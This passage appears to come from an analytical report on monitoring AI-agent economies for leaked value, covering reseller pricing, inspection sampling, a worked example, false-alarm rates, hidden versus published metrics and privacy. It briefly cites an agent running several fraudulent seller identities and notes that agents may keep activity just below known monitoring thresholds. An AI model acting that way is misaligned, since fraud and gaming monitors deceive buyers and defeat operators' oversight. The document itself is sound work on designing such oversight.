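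The discounts vary widely. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that one founder was offered access at 40–50% below list price. A seller in a Chinese news report, *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (元变量, 2026), charges about 70% below list price. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found that the median discount at the ten cheapest of 49 resellers was between 94% and 98%.

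Many causes of low outside prices are unrelated to leaked work. Start-ups sell credits they don't need, and some resellers pass on ordinary bulk discounts or local subsidies. Others sell the same access key to several customers or substitute a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 connections to models at three unofficial services, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through the unofficial ones. An outside price may therefore be for a different product. Credits on a ledger are easier to verify than a model, but an operator that tracks the price of whole accounts would need to check what buyers receive.

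If credits are cheaper outside the closed economy than inside, holders probably want to get out and can't redeem enough at the gateway, whereas a higher price outside probably means that outsiders want to get in. As with currencies, the price gap doesn't show how many credits are being traded. Completed sales are better evidence than advertised prices, which sellers can manipulate.

Comparing agents' computing use with their paid work requires a stable estimate of how much computing each credit of paid work normally takes. That estimate changes when agents switch models or take on harder tasks, and failed attempts use computing that nobody pays for. The comparison is most reliable if the operator runs the machines. If owners report their own computing use, a small gap between the reported amount and the amount expected from paid work is weak evidence of honesty.

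The gateway's payment records can be compared with the bank's, much as mirror statistics compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports. If the gateway records $10,000 of payments in a week and the bank records $10,400, the cause may be refunds, fees or payments that one side dated a day later. A persistent gap could mean that the gateway is faulty or its operator is dishonest. But private sales of credits don't pass through the gateway, so they create no gap. Agreement between the two records is also weak evidence if the same company keeps both.

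Random inspection needs fewer assumptions, but inspectors have to see payments made outside the market. Some of the payments they find may be for unrelated business between the same two owners. One agent can also hold several accounts, as in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), which studies a single language-model agent that runs several fraudulent seller identities at once. A sample of accounts therefore estimates the share of accounts that leak, not the share of agents or owners. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tying every agent to a verified legal owner, which would let inspectors sample owners instead.

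One-way transfers may be ordinary bookkeeping, and, as in RuneScape, a fall in them does not necessarily mean that leakage has fallen as much. Game operators also look for hoarding, but this may be a poor sign of leakage among AI agents. When Regmi and colleagues gave a cash grant to 20 of their 100 agents, the recipients still held 96.7% of it 311 simulated hours later. If honest agents hoard by default, a test for hoarding will flag many of them.

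In a closed economy, value is suspicious when it reaches somebody with no recorded reason to have it. This differs from the x402 research, where money that never reached an outsider was a sign of fake trade. If an owner redeems 50,000 credits after its agents earned 10,000 and it bought 5,000, the other 35,000 need an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as a parent company collecting money from its subsidiaries. The test works only if accounts are grouped correctly by owner, and it can't detect leakage until somebody redeems the credits.

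### An invented example

Suppose an operator sells and redeems credits at $0.01 each. In one week customers pay 700,000 credits for tasks, but judging by the computing logs, the agents did work worth 760,000. Credits sell for $0.007 each outside the system. Inspectors pick 300 accounts at random and find that six took payment outside it.

The computing gap is 60,000 credits, which is 8.6% of the paid work and worth $600 at the official price. Agents may have done that much work for outside customers, or ordinary tasks may have needed 8.6% more computing than the operator assumed, which a change of model could easily cause.

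The outside price is 30% below the official one. Expressed as a parallel premium, the same gap is 43%, because a dollar costs 100 credits at the gateway and about 143 outside. Some holders are evidently willing to take $7 for credits with a face value of $10, perhaps because they have reached the gateway's limit. The price does not measure how many credits they have sold, which could be 1,000 or 1 million.

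The inspection suggests that 2% of accounts took outside payment, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. This is the only direct evidence of the three, but it doesn't show how much the owners received or whether they sold work or credits.

The results make leakage likely, but they don't fit together as well as they seem to. If 2% of accounts did all the missing work, each did on average 4.3 times as much work off the books as the average account did for credits (8.6 ÷ 2). The ratio is two at the top of the interval for that share and about 12 at the bottom. A few very busy accounts could explain this, but part of the computing gap could also have an innocent explanation. The operator can investigate by comparing computing with paid work in the six accounts. If they used no more computing than their paid work required, their owners were probably selling credits rather than work.

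A single event could also produce all three signals. If the operator gave new customers free credits, some might sell them cheaply, which would lower the outside price and account for the outside payments. If the operator didn't count free credits as payment for tasks, there would also be a computing gap. Value would still have leaked, without any work leaving the market.

Inspecting more accounts would be the most useful next step. If inspectors examined 1,500 accounts and found 30 with outside payments, the estimate would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to about 1.4% to 2.8%.

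### False alarms

Even a good test can produce mostly false alerts when leaks are rare. Suppose 1,000 weekly readings include 20 real leaks, and the test catches 90% of leaks but also flags 5% of the honest readings:

true alerts = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alerts = 980 × 0.05 = 49

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or 27%, are right, and the test misses two leaks.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is not unusually high. *DeXposure-Claw* (2026), a system for supervising financial services on blockchains, forecasts the network of links between those services. It raises an alert when a statistic of the forecast is more than two standard deviations from its average over the previous 42 weeks. If the statistic followed a normal distribution, that would happen in just under 5% of ordinary weeks. The system monitors five statistics, and if they varied independently, at least one would trigger a false alarm in about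 a fifth of ordinary weeks.

If a second test had the same error rates as the first and their errors were unrelated, requiring both to be positive would let the operator catch about 16 of the 20 leaks with only two or three false alerts. But when Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model behind their agents, every outcome they measured changed. A model update in a real agent economy could push several indicators out of their normal ranges in the same week.

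Their results also suggest that an operator needs a long baseline. The agents' wealth ranking barely changed over two simulated weeks but shifted noticeably over 12, so an operator who based limits on the first two weeks could later mistake normal changes for suspicious ones.

False alerts burden honest owners as well as investigators. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight: automated overseers flag anomalies, automated adjudicators can freeze accounts or transactions while they gather evidence, and human experts take the hardest cases. If every alert in the example led to a freeze, 49 of the 67 freezes would affect honest agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* also suggests milder responses, such as higher fees or limits on how fast an agent can act. These are a better first response to a single alert, although they let a fast leak continue for longer.

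### Hidden or published metrics

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends "dynamic and hidden metrics" because, in line with Goodhart's law, agents that learn a fixed threshold are likely to keep their activity just below it. The paper proposes keeping the triggers for intervention secret, as in a financial audit, and withholding details of the monitoring system from the agents.

People who rely on the boundary have good reason to want published metrics. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found that many show users that an agent is working in a sandbox, but few show whether the sandbox is holding. They want interfaces to display "sandbox health", including any evidence of leakage. They discuss sandboxes that confine software, but their reasoning also applies to those that confine markets.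 Requiring companies to display this information would encourage them to develop ways of detecting leaks. They leave open which metrics to use, and warn that poor ones could make a broken sandbox look healthy.

Secret metrics also make the operator harder to check. An operator that earns fees from trade has a reason to report little leakage. *Distributional AGI Safety* itself warns that powerful interests could capture the market's central infrastructure. It calls for several independent overseers and for standards on disclosing incidents, capabilities and resource use. Frequent changes to the metrics would also make it hard to compare one period with the next.

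Much of this conflict disappears if the operator publishes its methods but not every detail. Random inspection works even when everyone knows about it, as long as nobody can predict which accounts inspectors will choose. Publicity may help, since Danish taxpayers reported more income when they received letters threatening a higher chance of an audit. An operator could publish the results of random inspections every quarter, using a fixed definition, and keep only its alert thresholds secret. Independent auditors would still need to see those thresholds.

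### Privacy

Monitoring also exposes honest users' private information. A record of an agent's tasks may reveal a company's plans, and inspecting outside payments means examining owners' bank records. A market operator normally has no right to see those records, so it would have to make access a condition of entry or rely on an authority with legal powers.

*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests protecting users with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. An owner might prove that its redemptions don't exceed its recorded earnings without naming its customers. But such a proof covers only the records that go into it, so it would miss a dollar payment between two owners, which isn't on the ledger.

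The paper also proposes making an agent's separate dealings difficult to link, so that nobody can track its user. That would undermine searches for one-way transfers and unexplained redemptions, because both require linked records. An operator could continuously monitor outside prices, total computing and gateway totals without data about individuals, and examine individual accounts only in random inspections or after an alert.
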